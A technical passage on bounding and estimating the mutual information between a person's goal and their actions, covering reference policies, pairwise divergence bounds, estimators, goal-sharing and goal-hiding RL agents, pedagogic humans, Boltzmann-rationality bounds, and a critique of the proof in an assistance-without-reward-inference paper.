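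If the reference ignores past actions, the bound counts repeated evidence twice. For two reaches at $\beta=1$ and even odds, a uniform reference gives a bound of 0.320 bits, although the reaches carry only 0.287. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) derives the best reference for a whole sequence, which mixes the policies for the different tasks and weights each by that task's probability given what has happened so far. After one reach for the tea tin, this reference assigns probability 0.607 to a second reach for it.

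### Comparing the goals with each other

The table used her policy for one goal as the reference for all of them. Each goal's policy gives a valid bound in this way, so the average of these bounds is also valid:

$$I(R;A)\le\sum_{r}\sum_{r'}P(r)\,P(r')\,D\big(P(\cdot\mid r)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid r')\big)$$

This is the average divergence between the policies for two goals drawn independently from the prior. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *CLUB* as a general upper bound on mutual information and proved that it is exact only when the two variables are independent. In the example, the two policies diverge by 2.536 bits in either direction, and the two drawn goals differ with probability $2\times0.9\times0.1=0.18$, so the bound is 0.456 bits.

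The pairwise bound works well if goals change behaviour only slightly, but it grows without limit as the policies become more different. At even odds, the bound is 1.268 bits for the same person and 3.25 bits for one who takes the right tin 99% of the time. It is infinite for a person who always takes the right tin.

Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, use the same divergences more efficiently. They bound the entropy of a mixture of distributions, and the goal-averaged policy is such a mixture. Subtracting the conditional entropy gives

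$$I(R;A)\le-\sum_r P(r)\,\ln\sum_{r'}P(r')\,e^{-D(P(\cdot\mid r)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid r'))}$$

with everything in nats. The exponential turns a very large divergence into a number close to zero, so this bound never exceeds the entropy of the goal. It is also never looser than the plain pairwise average. In the example it is 0.309 bits. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure, the Bhattacharyya distance $-\ln\sum_a\sqrt{P(a\mid r)P(a\mid r')}$, turns the formula into a lower bound, which is 0.117 bits here. The true value of 0.211 lies between the two.

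Kolchinsky and Tracey prove that the two bounds are equal when the distributions form clusters, with nearly identical distributions within each cluster and very different ones in different clusters. For goals, the clusters are the behaviour classes, and both bounds equal the entropy of those classes.

The pairwise formulas are more useful for continuous actions than for the two tins, where the goal-averaged policy takes one line to compute. Suppose a person reaches for one of two cups 10 cm apart, and her hand lands around the cup she wants in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The entropy of a mixture of two bell curves has no known closed formula, but the divergence between them does. If she is equally likely to want either cup, the formulas give bounds of 0.087 and 0.316 bits on the information her reach carries about which one she wants.

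### Estimating the information from data

Suppose the person's policy is unknown, and a researcher has only recordings of people acting, labeled with each person's goal. The researcher can train a program to guess the goal from the actions. The average log probability that the program assigns to the true goal, minus the average that the prior assigns to it, is a lower bound on the mutual information between goal and actions, as in the work of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues.

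A guesser's success proves that the actions reveal at least a certain amount about the goal, but its failure proves very little, because it may simply be a bad guesser. For example, the two helpings of the buffet diner who either switches dishes or sticks with one carry 1 bit together, but a program that looks at one helping at a time would miss this information. Showing that people reveal *little* requires an upper bound, such as the one from a reference policy.

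This upper bound requires the exact policy for each goal. Poole and colleagues had in mind systems whose designers know this policy because they built the part that produces it. Nobody knows a person's exact policy, so the researcher has to fit a model to the person's behaviour, and errors in the model lower the estimate. Suppose the researcher models the person in the example as taking the right tin only 60% of the time, and uses a uniform reference. Averaging the log ratios over her real choices then gives 0.205 bits instead of 0.531. This estimate is below the true mutual information of 0.211 bits, so it is not an upper bound.

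Errors in the reference push the estimate up and errors in the fitted policy push it down, so the estimate can be too high or too low. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, study an estimator of this kind, which fits one model to each of the two entropies and subtracts. They acknowledge that it guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound, but recommend it because it gave realistic values in their experiments.

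Cheng and colleagues show when the pairwise bound still holds if a neural network has to learn the policies. The estimate is still an upper bound if the learned model fits the real pairs of goals and actions better than randomly shuffled pairs, as measured by KL divergence. Otherwise, its error is smaller than $\varepsilon$, which limits how far the true policies lie from the learned ones. With the 60% model, the pairwise estimate falls from 0.456 to 0.084 bits, which is 0.127 bits too low but within the guaranteed limit of 0.326. However, calculating this limit requires the true policy, which the researcher doesn't have.

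Lower bounds can also be unreliable. InfoNCE, a popular method, tests whether a program can pick out the true partner of an observation from $K$ candidates. Poole and colleagues point out that its estimate cannot exceed $\log K$, which is 6 bits for 64 candidates. Another method, MINE, trains a network to score real pairs higher than shuffled ones. In practice its estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds, because it approximates one of its terms from a sample. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that under some conditions the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. They also found that existing estimators failed basic checks. For example, the estimates did not always satisfy the data-processing inequality or add up for independent pairs.

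McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on every method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from $N$ samples. If the bound must hold with 99% confidence for any distribution, then with 50 samples or more it will almost always be at most $2\ln N+5$ nats. This is because a distribution with many rare outcomes can produce the same kind of sample as one with far fewer outcomes, and the bound must hold for both.

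This limit hardly matters for short lists of goals. With a thousand samples, it allows a guarantee of up to 27 bits, and identifying one folder among 1,024 takes only 10 bits. The limit would matter if the goal were a detailed description containing hundreds of bits.

When the goals and actions both come from small finite sets, data alone can give a guaranteed upper limit on the mutual information. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) first bounds how far the observed frequencies can lie from the true probabilities, and then how much the mutual information can change over that distance. The intervals hold for any distribution and sample size. A researcher could use one to certify that a single choice between two tins reveals little about the goal. But the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the window,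 so long windows would need enormous samples.

### Training agents to share or hide a goal

Strouse and colleagues use the identity at the start of this section to train an agent, Alice, on the objective described earlier, which is reward plus $\lambda$ times goal information. The weight $\lambda$ is positive for sharing a goal and negative for hiding it. At every step, the algorithm computes the divergence of her policy for the current goal from her base policy and adds $\lambda$ times this divergence to her reward. It also adjusts her policy directly to raise or lower the divergence in the current state. Alice trains without the observer and has no model of him.

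Their first environment is a five-by-five grid in which the goal is either the top left or the top right corner. Alice gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for reaching the other corner. With $\lambda=0.025$, she moves sideways at once in most states, so her first step reveals the goal. With $\lambda=-0.025$, she walks straight up and turns only when waiting longer would lengthen her route. Hiding the goal doesn't reduce her reward in this environment, because many routes are equally short.

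The researchers then froze Alice's policy and trained a second agent, Bob, who had to work out the goal by watching her. When Alice hid her goal, Bob took about 30% longer to reach it than when she shared it, and Alice beat him to it more often by a similar margin. Without the information term, the results fell in between, though closer to those for sharing. Bob had 200,000 steps in which to learn how this particular Alice behaves, so his difficulty was probably not just a failure to understand her habits. (The comparison uses the best of ten Bobs for each of five Alices in each condition.)

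In the second environment, each agent needs a key to open a door. Alice can take the key for the correct door, or hide her goal by taking a master key that opens both doors but lies on a longer path. Bob starts closer to the doors, so he wins if he learns the goal early. When Alice had no information term or was trying to share her goal, she never took the master key, and Bob beat or tied with her in nearly every episode. With $\lambda=-0.25$, she took it from about half of her starting positions, and Bob beat or tied with her much less than half the time. She had learned to give up some reward in training to hide her goal, which helped her once she had a rival.

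The base policy is easy to calculate with two goals but may not be with many, in which case a reference policy can replace it. This gives an upper bound on the information, so it works only for training an agent to hide its goal. Lowering the bound limits the information, but raising it may only make the bound looser. An agent that is meant to reveal its goal needs a lower bound, such as the score of a program that guesses the goal.

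Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, use a reference to penalise goal information, though secrecy is not their aim. They want agents to form habits that work for many goals and to depart from them only when it pays. Their agent first encodes the goal and the state into an internal signal $Z$, and then chooses an action from $Z$ and the state. By the data-processing inequality, the action can't carry more information about the goal than $Z$ does. The penalty is the divergence of $Z$ from a fixed bell curve, which in turn is at least the information in $Z$. (The main text of the paper prints the second inequality the wrong way round, but its appendix correctly describes the penalty as an upper bound.)

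They trained agents to find an object in a building of nine small rooms and tested them in buildings with larger rooms:

| Agent | Success in medium rooms | Success in large rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent told its goal | 56% | 36% |
| InfoBot without the penalty | 44% | 24% |
| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |

The middle row shows that the improvement comes from the penalty, not the design of the network. The penalised agent went straight from doorway to doorway and looked into each room from there, a strategy that works in a building of any size.

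Goyal and colleagues call the states where the divergence is high *decision states*. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end of the bar, the only decision state is the junction, because the agent acts the same way until it gets there, whichever goal it has. Decision states are therefore the ones worth watching for an observer. However, the divergence in InfoBot is calculated for the agent's internal signal, so it limits how much the action in a state can reveal but doesn't measure how much it does reveal.

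Tirumala and colleagues learn the reference policy instead of fixing it. They penalise the divergence of each task's policy from a shared "behaviour prior" that doesn't know the task, and they alternate between improving the policies and improving the prior. For a given prior, the best policy for a task multiplies the prior's probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value. For given policies, the best prior is the posterior-weighted mixture described earlier. Updating the policies lowers the upper bound but reduces reward somewhat, and updating the prior makes the bound tight again. If the designers also withhold part of the situation from the prior, such as the positions of objects, it can capture only general patterns of movement. The penalty then also includes behaviour that responds to those objects, even if it has nothing to do with the task,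 so it is a looser bound on the information about the task.

### People who act to teach

People may also choose their actions to inform an assistant, as the cook does when she starts with tomatoes to signal soup. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) combines this behaviour with Boltzmann-rational choice. The human is *pedagogic*, meaning she values an action partly for its effect on the robot's belief. The robot is *pragmatic*, meaning it expects this and interprets her actions accordingly. Her policy and the robot's interpretation depend on each other, so the method solves for a consistent pair.

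In a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes, the pair cooked the right meal this often:

| Rationality of the human | Human ignores the robot's inferences | Human teaches, robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching hardly helps at $\beta=1$, presumably because random errors obscure the signals. It helps most at $\beta=5$. Even a perfectly rational cook who ignores the robot's inferences fails 29% of the time, because the best actions for different recipes overlap.

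The solution need not be unique. If a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, using the blue button for the red object and the red button for the blue one works just as well as matching the colors, provided both sides use the same code. The paper relies on people's tendency to settle on the obvious convention.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a class of tasks in which a single action is enough to reveal the goal. At one stage of their block-building task, a block to the side suits both shapes and a block on top suits only the second. If the two shapes are equally likely, a perfectly rational builder who ignores the robot reveals 0.311 bits with her move. If she considers how the robot will respond, she always places the block on top for the second shape, because that move can only mean the second shape. A block to the side then signals the first shape,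 and her move reveals the full 1 bit. She loses nothing by doing this, because both moves were equally good for building the second shape.

The builder in this model chooses her teaching signal by imagining a robot that doesn't expect teaching. If that robot initially gives the first shape a probability below 1/3 and responds almost without error, it will build the second shape whichever move she makes. Signalling correctly then has a tiny advantage, which only an extremely rational person would act on. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that her rationality parameter has to grow exponentially with the robot's for the signal to stay clear.

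A robot that expects teaching can also be wrong about the person. Suppose its prior for the first shape is 0.2, and everyone acts without slips. Its best guess after her move is then wrong this often:

| | She ignores the robot | She teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects no teaching | 20% | 20% |
| Robot expects teaching | 40% | 0% |

If she ignores the robot and wants the second shape, she places a block to the side half the time, and a robot that expects teaching takes this as proof of the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge this worry in earlier work, but reply that such a robot at least gives the person control, since she can steer it to either shape from any starting belief. The robot that expects no teaching builds the second shape whatever she does. This defence assumes that she learns how the robot interprets her moves. Both studies of teaching rely on theory and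 simulation, so they don't establish how often people would teach the robot, although the participants in Ho and colleagues' experiment did change their routes when they knew somebody would learn from them.

A bound computed from a reference policy applies only to the behaviour used to compute it, so it may not hold when people start teaching. On the block task, the tightest bound for builders who work alone is 0.311 bits. If the same builders notice that a robot is watching and start to signal, their moves can carry more than three times that much information about the goal.

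## Bounds for a noisily rational person

A bound from a reference policy requires the person's exact policy for every goal, and nobody knows that. If she is Boltzmann-rational, two numbers are enough. One is $\beta$. The other is $\Delta$, the largest difference in value between any two of her available actions under any of her possible goals. Whatever she wants, the KL divergence of her policy from uniform choice is then at most $\beta^2\Delta^2/8$ nats. The average divergence from a policy that ignores the goal is never less than the goal information, so for a single action

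$$I(R;A_t\mid h)\;\le\;\min\!\left(\ln|\mathcal A|,\ \frac{\beta^2\Delta^2}{8}\right)\ \text{nats}$$

The first term is the counting ceiling. Neither term depends on the prior or the number of goals, so the bound holds for every observer. Dividing the bound by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it from nats to bits.

### Deriving the bound

Fix a goal and a situation, and write $Q(a)$ for the value of action $a$. Now imagine raising the person's rationality gradually from 0 to $\beta$, and call the current level $t$. Her policy at that level is $p_t(a)\propto e^{tQ(a)}$, and its divergence from the uniform policy $u$ is

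$$D(p_t\,\|\,u)=t\,m(t)-\ln\Big(\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_a e^{tQ(a)}\Big)$$

where $m(t)$ is the average value of the actions she takes. At $t=0$ she chooses uniformly and the divergence is zero. As $t$ increases, the logarithm grows at the rate $m(t)$, and $m(t)$ itself grows at the rate $v(t)$, the variance of the values under $p_t$. The first term therefore grows at the rate $m(t)+t\,v(t)$. Subtracting the growth of the logarithm leaves $t\,v(t)$, so

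$$D(p_\beta\,\|\,u)=\int_0^\beta t\,v(t)\,dt$$

The last step is to bound the variance. The variance is never larger than the mean squared distance from any fixed point, such as the midpoint between the best and worst values. No value is more than $\Delta/2$ from that midpoint, so the variance is at most $\Delta^2/4$, and the integral is at most $\frac{\Delta^2}{4}\cdot\frac{\beta^2}{2}=\frac{\beta^2\Delta^2}{8}$.

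*Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) gives an equivalent formula for learning algorithms that choose among hypotheses by the same exponential rule. Plotting the person's average value $m(t)$ against $t$ produces a curve that never falls. By the formula, the divergence is the area between that curve and a horizontal line at its final height.

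The same inequality is useful in differential privacy, a field that limits how much published results reveal about any one individual's data. One of its standard tools, the exponential mechanism, picks an option at random with a probability that depends exponentially on the option's score, which is Boltzmann choice under another name. Rogers and Steinke (2021), in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, give a proof that needs no integral. Applied to the person, it starts from the log ratio $L(a)=\ln\frac{p_\beta(a)}{u(a)}$, which equals $\beta Q(a)$ plus a constant and so spans a range of at most $\beta\Delta$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for random variables with a limited range, then gives

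$$\mathbb E\big[e^{-L}\big]\le \exp\!\Big(-\mathbb E[L]+\frac{\beta^2\Delta^2}{8}\Big)$$

with both averages taken over her choices. The left-hand side is exactly 1, because her own probabilities cancel and the uniform ones add up to 1. The average of $L$, which is the KL divergence, therefore can't exceed $\beta^2\Delta^2/8$. A cruder analysis, which uses only the fact that no log ratio is larger than $\beta\Delta$ in size, gives $\beta^2\Delta^2/2$, four times as much. (For values between 0 and 1, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* relies on a similar lemma with $0.135\,\beta^2$ in place of $0.125\,\beta^2$.)

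### Comparison with the true values

In the tea and coffee example, the right tin is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so $\Delta=1$. In nats, the two ceilings and the true goal information are:

| β | β²Δ²/8 | Counting ceiling | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.693 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.693 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 0.693 | 0.603 |

The new bound is very close to the actual mutual information at low $\beta$, but it is useless at $\beta=4$, where counting the tins gives a tighter bound. The new bound is tighter than the counting bound when $\beta\Delta$ is below 2.35 for two options, or below 5.2 for a keyboard with 30 keys.

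The bound becomes loose because the proof assumes the largest possible variance at every level of rationality. The variance is at its maximum of 0.25 when the person chooses between the tins at random. It falls to 0.197 at $\beta=1$ and to 0.018 at $\beta=4$, where she nearly always takes the tin worth 1.

Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, work out the largest divergence possible when the log ratios span a range $\eta$:

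$$\frac{\eta}{e^\eta-1}+\ln\frac{e^\eta-1}{\eta}-1$$

With $\eta=\beta\Delta$, this gives 0.123, 0.474 and 1.670 nats for $\eta=1$, 2 and 4. The improvement on $\eta^2/8$ is tiny at $\eta=1$ and still modest at $\eta=4$. A formula that uses only $\beta\Delta$ could not do much better, because simple examples come very close to this limit. With three equally likely drinks in the cupboard, one reach at $\beta=1$ carries 0.123 nats, and with five drinks at $\beta=2$ it carries 0.474. Both agree with the exact limit to three decimal places.

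For the cupboard with tea, coffee, cocoa and chicory, the lowest upper bound so far on the mutual information between the person's goal and one reach was 1.5 bits, from the behaviour classes. At $\beta=1$, the new upper bound is 0.180 bits, and the true value is 0.137 bits.

### Values that all goals share

Suppose the person can also choose bleach instead of tea or coffee, and that drinking bleach is worth −20 whatever she wants. $\Delta$ rises from 1 to 21 and the bound at $\beta=1$ rises to 55 nats, although an observer learns nothing about her goal from the bleach.

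We can solve this problem by replacing the uniform reference policy with that of a Boltzmann-rational person who values each action at its average over the goals, $\bar Q(a)$, and so also avoids the bleach. The log ratio between the real policy and the reference is then $\beta\,(Q_r(a)-\bar Q(a))$ plus a constant, so only the differences between goals contribute to its range. For somebody who wants tea, $Q_r(a)-\bar Q(a)$ is 0.5 for the tea tin, −0.5 for the coffee tin and 0 for the bleach, so the range is 1 and the bound is again 0.125 nats. Rogers and Steinke's analysis also needs only the range of the *changes* in the scores, because it compares the mechanism's behaviour on two data sets.

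High stakes alone therefore don't make an action informative. A driver who stays on the road avoids a huge loss, but she would do so under nearly any goal.

### Several actions

For a window of $K+1$ actions, the chain rule gives one term per action, each conditioned on what came before. If the values span at most $\Delta$ in every situation that can come up, each term is at most $\beta^2\Delta^2/8$, so

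$$I(R;A_t,\dots,A_{t+K}\mid h)\;\le\;(K+1)\,\min\!\left(\ln|\mathcal A|,\ \frac{\beta^2\Delta^2}{8}\right)$$

An assistant usually sees the states between the actions as well. The same limit covers the actions and states together if the environment and the assistant respond only to the observed history, because each state then adds no information about her goal beyond what the observer has already seen. But if her husband has told the waiter that she wants tea, and the waiter puts the kettle on, an observer who sees the kettle may learn her goal before she has done anything. A limit on the information from her actions doesn't cover what the observer learns this way.

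If the observer sees only the actions, a weaker condition is enough, namely that her list of options doesn't depend on her goal. Her next action then follows a mixture of Boltzmann policies, one for each situation she might be in, and mixing policies can't raise their average divergence from uniform choice. Suppose instead that the waiter knows whether she wants tea or coffee and brings a menu of only that drink, and she picks from it completely at random. With $\beta=0$ the formula gives 0 bits, but her order reveals which drink she wants, which is 1 bit.

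Privacy researchers face a similar problem when an analyst asks a series of questions about the same data, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating* (2020) studies how privacy losses accumulate in this case, and treats mechanisms with a bounded range, including the exponential mechanism, as a separate class because their losses accumulate more slowly.

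At $\beta=1$, the bound for two reaches between tea and coffee is 0.361 bits, while the true value is 0.287. For three reaches, the bound is 0.541 bits and the true value is 0.392. The gap widens because the bound does not account for overlap in the information the reaches give. By the sixth reach, the bound exceeds 1 bit, the total information in the goal.

### Small stakes and noisy choices

The bound depends on the square of $\beta\Delta$, so halving either the stakes or the rationality parameter cuts it to a quarter. If a person is choosing between two brands of tea and the one she prefers is worth only 0.1 more to her, then at $\beta=1$ each choice gives at most 0.00125 nats, or 0.0018 bits, of information about her goal. She has to choose 555 times before the bound for the whole window reaches 1 bit. The bound for ten such choices is a tenth of the bound for a single choice with a stake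 of 1.

This part of the bound does not depend on how many options the person has. At $\beta\Delta=1$, identifying one of 1,024 equally likely folders with certainty takes at least 56 actions, even if the person chooses each action from thousands of options.

How carefully the person chooses depends on the stake in the *action*, which can be far smaller than the stake in the goal. If putting the wrong tin back lowers her reward by 0.1, then reaching for it loses her only about 0.1, however much she cares about her drink. Under the model, she will therefore be careless with reversible actions, and they will reveal little about her goal. Chan and colleagues show the opposite effect in a simulated grid of ice, where a walker with $\beta=100$ behaves more like a perfectly rational one when both rewards are worth 4 than when both are worth 1, because the differences in value are larger.

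Harrison and Manurangsi also analyse randomised response, in which a respondent protects a secret by sometimes giving a random false answer. With $k$ possible answers, the respondent gives the true one with probability $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+k-1)$. If $\beta=\varepsilon$, the tea-or-coffee person picks the right tin out of $k$ with the same probability, so her absent-mindedness hides her goal as well as randomised response hides a secret.

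### When β is unknown or varies

If all we know about $\beta$ is an upper limit, we can put that limit into the formula. An average is not safe. Suppose the person is distracted half the time, with $\beta=0$, and attentive the other half, with $\beta=2$. The average is 1, which gives a bound of 0.125 nats. But an observer who can tell when she is distracted gets nothing from those reaches and 0.328 nats from the others, an average of 0.164. The right quantity is the average of $\beta^2$, which is 2 here and gives a bound of 0.25 nats. (This assumes that her attention has nothing to do with her goal, since otherwise her attention would itself be evidence.)

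The same applies if $\beta$ changes from one action to the next. If the person makes nine hasty choices at $\beta=0.5$ and one careful choice at $\beta=2$, the separate bounds add up to 0.781 nats, including 0.5 nats from the careful choice.

Such variation is likely in practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models on people's choices between pairs of outputs, and usually assumes that one fixed $\beta$ describes the noise in all the choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead adjusts $\beta$, giving less weight to choices that are expected to be less faithful to people's real preferences.

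A researcher can also avoid estimating $\beta$ and $\Delta$ separately. A Boltzmann-rational person takes her best action $e^{\beta\Delta}$ times as often as her worst, so $\beta\Delta$ is the logarithm of an odds ratio that the researcher can measure. If no option is more than twice as likely as another, whatever the goal, one action carries at most $(\ln 2)^2/8=0.060$ nats, or 0.087 bits. Rogers and Steinke's proof assumes only that the range of the log ratios is limited, so this bound holds even if the person isn't Boltzmann-rational.

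### How well the model fits people

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) calls the Boltzmann rule the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning and derives it from a set of axioms. One axiom is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of the others. Another common rule, ε-greedy, violates this axiom because it takes the best action most of the time and otherwise picks at random. Under this rule, a person who prefers tea to coffee and picks at random 20% of the time takes tea nine times as often as coffee. If she can also choose cocoa, which she likes better than either, she takes tea and coffee equally often.

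The axioms are a reason to choose the Boltzmann rule when designing a system, but they don't show that people follow it. The paper treats independence as appropriate only in some cases, such as when the actions are independent. Under the Boltzmann rule, somebody who is indifferent between tea and coffee would take tea two-thirds of the time once the cupboard contained a second, identical tin of tea, but probably few people would do this.

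The bound depends more on whether people become careless when little is at stake. An ε-greedy person doesn't. If she acts at random 10% of the time and prefers one of two brands by only 0.01, she still takes it 95% of the time, and one choice carries 0.714 bits about which brand she prefers. For the same choice, the Boltzmann bound at $\beta=1$ is 0.000018 bits. People often follow slight preferences consistently when comparing the options takes no effort, as with two familiar brands. A value of $\beta$ that fits a difficult task can therefore be much too low for an easy one.

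Some departures from the Boltzmann rule do not raise the bound. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adds two habits to the rule, a tendency to repeat the previous action and occasional choices that ignore the values. The paper studies language models rather than people, but people plausibly have both habits. If the habits are the same under every goal, we can build them into the reference policy, and the bound stays at $\beta^2\Delta^2/8$ or falls. The paper also warns that behaviour can fit a Boltzmann rule even when the process behind it neither computes the values nor follows the rule.

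People who are still learning are a harder case because they act on estimated values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality is not a model of learning. The paper models a learner who applies the Boltzmann rule to estimates that approach the truth over time, meaning the total error grows more slowly than the number of attempts. If each estimate is off by at most $e$, the estimates can span a range of up to $\Delta+2e$. With $\Delta=1$ and $e=0.5$, the bound at $\beta=1$ rises from 0.125 to 0.5 nats. In the earlier example of a drinks machine with two equivalent buttons, the true values give $\Delta=0$ and a bound of zero, but the newcomer's second press carried 0.160 bits.

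Systematic errors can make the bound wrong in a similar way, when an analyst treats them as noise but an observer can predict them. Suppose the person takes the right tin whenever the kitchen is light and the wrong one whenever it is dark, because somebody rearranged the shelf and she reaches from memory. If it is dark 26.9% of the time, her overall success rate is 73.1%. An analyst who fits a Boltzmann model to that rate will estimate $\beta=1$ and conclude that one reach carries at most 0.180 bits. An observer who knows about the shelf and can see whether the light is on learns the full 1 bit from every reach.

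The observer may make this mistake too. When the short-sighted walker in Chan and colleagues' grid heads for the smaller reward, an observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the smaller reward is worth almost as much as the larger one. In their experiments, using the wrong model of the person harmed inference far more than any difference in how informative the biases were. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness still worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

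Testing the model on real people is difficult because a researcher can't observe their true goals. Chan and colleagues point out that asking participants about their goals doesn't solve this, since the researcher would have to assume which biases affect their answers. An experimenter can avoid the problem by assigning the goals, as Ho and colleagues did when they told participants which tiles were safe. The experimenter could then calculate the odds ratio directly from how often participants took each action, though people may pursue their own goals more carefully than assigned ones.

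## The proof that links empowerment to reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a theoretical reason to expect that an assistant can help a person without estimating her goal. The assistant tries to increase the influence of the person's actions on the future, and the paper proves that this influence gives a lower bound on her expected reward. The proof connects influence to reward through goal information, because the goal shapes how she behaves, and therefore where she ends up, and also determines how much she values being there. It bounds influence by goal information and then bounds goal information by reward.

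Several steps of the proof in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* do not hold as written, but later papers cite the theorem as an established result. As of February 2026, the paper's latest version was from January 2025, and its listing mentioned no erratum.

### The claim

The paper measures influence on a random future state, $S^+$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how far ahead this state tends to lie, which is about ten steps for $\gamma=0.9$ and about a hundred for $\gamma=0.99$. *Effective empowerment* adds up the influence of all the person's actions, with later ones counting less:

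$$\mathcal E_\gamma=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(A_t;S^+\mid h_t)\Big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the history before action $A_t$. "Effective" means that the formula uses the person's actual behaviour, where ordinary empowerment uses the most influential behaviour possible. Somebody who presses the tea button 90% of the time on a working drinks machine has 0.469 bits of effective influence on the next drink, although her empowerment is 1 bit. (The paper's geometric explanation equates the mutual information with the largest divergence that any action can cause from the average future. That is true only of the most influential behaviour. For this person the largest divergence is 3.32 bits, from the coffee button.)

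The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The person is Boltzmann-rational, given how the robot behaves.
- *Skill coverage*: her reward function is a random division of a fixed total among all the states of the world, with every division equally likely.
- *Ergodicity*: for some pair of human and robot policies, every state has a positive probability of coming up.
- The horizon is long, which means that $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

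Write $J$ for the person's expected discounted reward, averaged over reward functions and starting states. The paper scales rewards so that $J$ lies between 0 and 1. Theorem 3.1 then states that

$$\sqrt{\mathcal E_\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

At $\beta=1$, for example, an effective empowerment of 0.1 nats would guarantee a $J$ of at least 0.86. Since $J$ cannot exceed 1, the theorem also implies that effective empowerment cannot exceed $(\beta/e)^2$, or 0.135 nats at $\beta=1$.

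The proof is a chain of inequalities for $\gamma$ approaching 1, with $A$ standing for a window of $K+1$ actions:

$$\mathcal E_\gamma\;\underbrace{\le}_{\text{chain rule}}\;I(S^+;A\mid h)\;\underbrace{\le}_{\text{Lemma B.1}}\;I(R;A\mid h)\;\underbrace{\le}_{\text{Lemma B.3}}\;\Big(\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathbb E[Q]\Big)^2\le\Big(\frac{\beta}{e}\,J\Big)^2$$

Lemma B.2, a bound on the entropy of a Boltzmann choice, goes into the proof of Lemma B.3.

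### Lemma B.1: influence on the far future

Suppose that a person can undo anything she does. After long enough, her whereabouts depend on her habits and no longer on where she started, and her habits depend on her goal. Once an observer knows the goal, her present action adds nothing to what the observer can predict about the distant future. The goal therefore screens off the actions from the far future, and the data-processing inequality gives

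$$I(S^+;A\mid h)\le I(R;A\mid h)$$

This reasoning is sound, but it changes what the left-hand side means. If the effects of every action eventually disappear, an action can predict the distant future only because it is evidence of what the person wants. For example, someone who walks towards the kitchen today will probably spend time in kitchens next year because she likes cooking, not because of today's walk.

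The lemma fails if some choices are permanent. For example, a hall might lead to two rooms whose doors lock permanently behind whoever enters. A person is equally likely to want either room, and at $\beta=1$ she enters the right one 73.1% of the time. She stays in the room she chose, so her action carries 1 bit of information about the distant future but only 0.160 bits about her goal. The other 0.840 bits are influence on the future that comes from her mistakes and doesn't depend on her goal.

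The paper's ergodicity assumption does not exclude this case. It requires only that *some* pair of policies gives every state a positive probability, and a person in the hall can reach either room. The proof requires a stronger condition: under the policies that the person and the robot actually follow, past states must eventually stop affecting the probabilities of future ones. A robot that locks doors would violate this condition, yet a designer would particularly want a guarantee against such a robot.

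### Lemma B.2: the entropy of a noisy choice

Lemma B.2 states that a Boltzmann choice among $k$ options with values between 0 and 1 has an entropy of at least $\ln k-(\beta/e)^2$ nats. This is true because the bound for noisily rational people gives a slightly stronger lower bound of $\ln k-\beta^2/8$.

However, the paper's proof has a gap. It calculates the entropy when one option is worth 1 and all the others 0, and treats this as the worst case, which is wrong when there are many options. For ten options at $\beta=1$, a single best option lowers the entropy by 0.073 nats below its maximum, but three equally good best options lower it by 0.122 nats. The lemma still holds because no arrangement of values can lower the entropy by more than 0.125 nats.

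### Lemma B.3: from goal information to reward

Lemma B.3 starts from the two entropies, puts a ceiling on the marginal entropy and uses Lemma B.2 for the conditional entropy. With $\hat A$ for a window of random actions, its steps are

$$I(R;A\mid h)\le\log(K|\mathcal A|)-H(A\mid R,h)\le\Big(\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathbb E\big[Q(A)-Q(\hat A)\big]\Big)^2\le\Big(\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathbb E[Q(A)]\Big)^2$$

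The paper's ceiling on the marginal entropy is wrong, but easy to correct. A window of $K+1$ actions can have an entropy of up to $(K+1)\log|\mathcal A|$. For two reaches between two tins, $K=1$ and the paper's expression is 0.693 nats, but the true marginal entropy at $\beta=1$ is 1.363 nats. For a single action, $K=0$ and the expression is the logarithm of zero.

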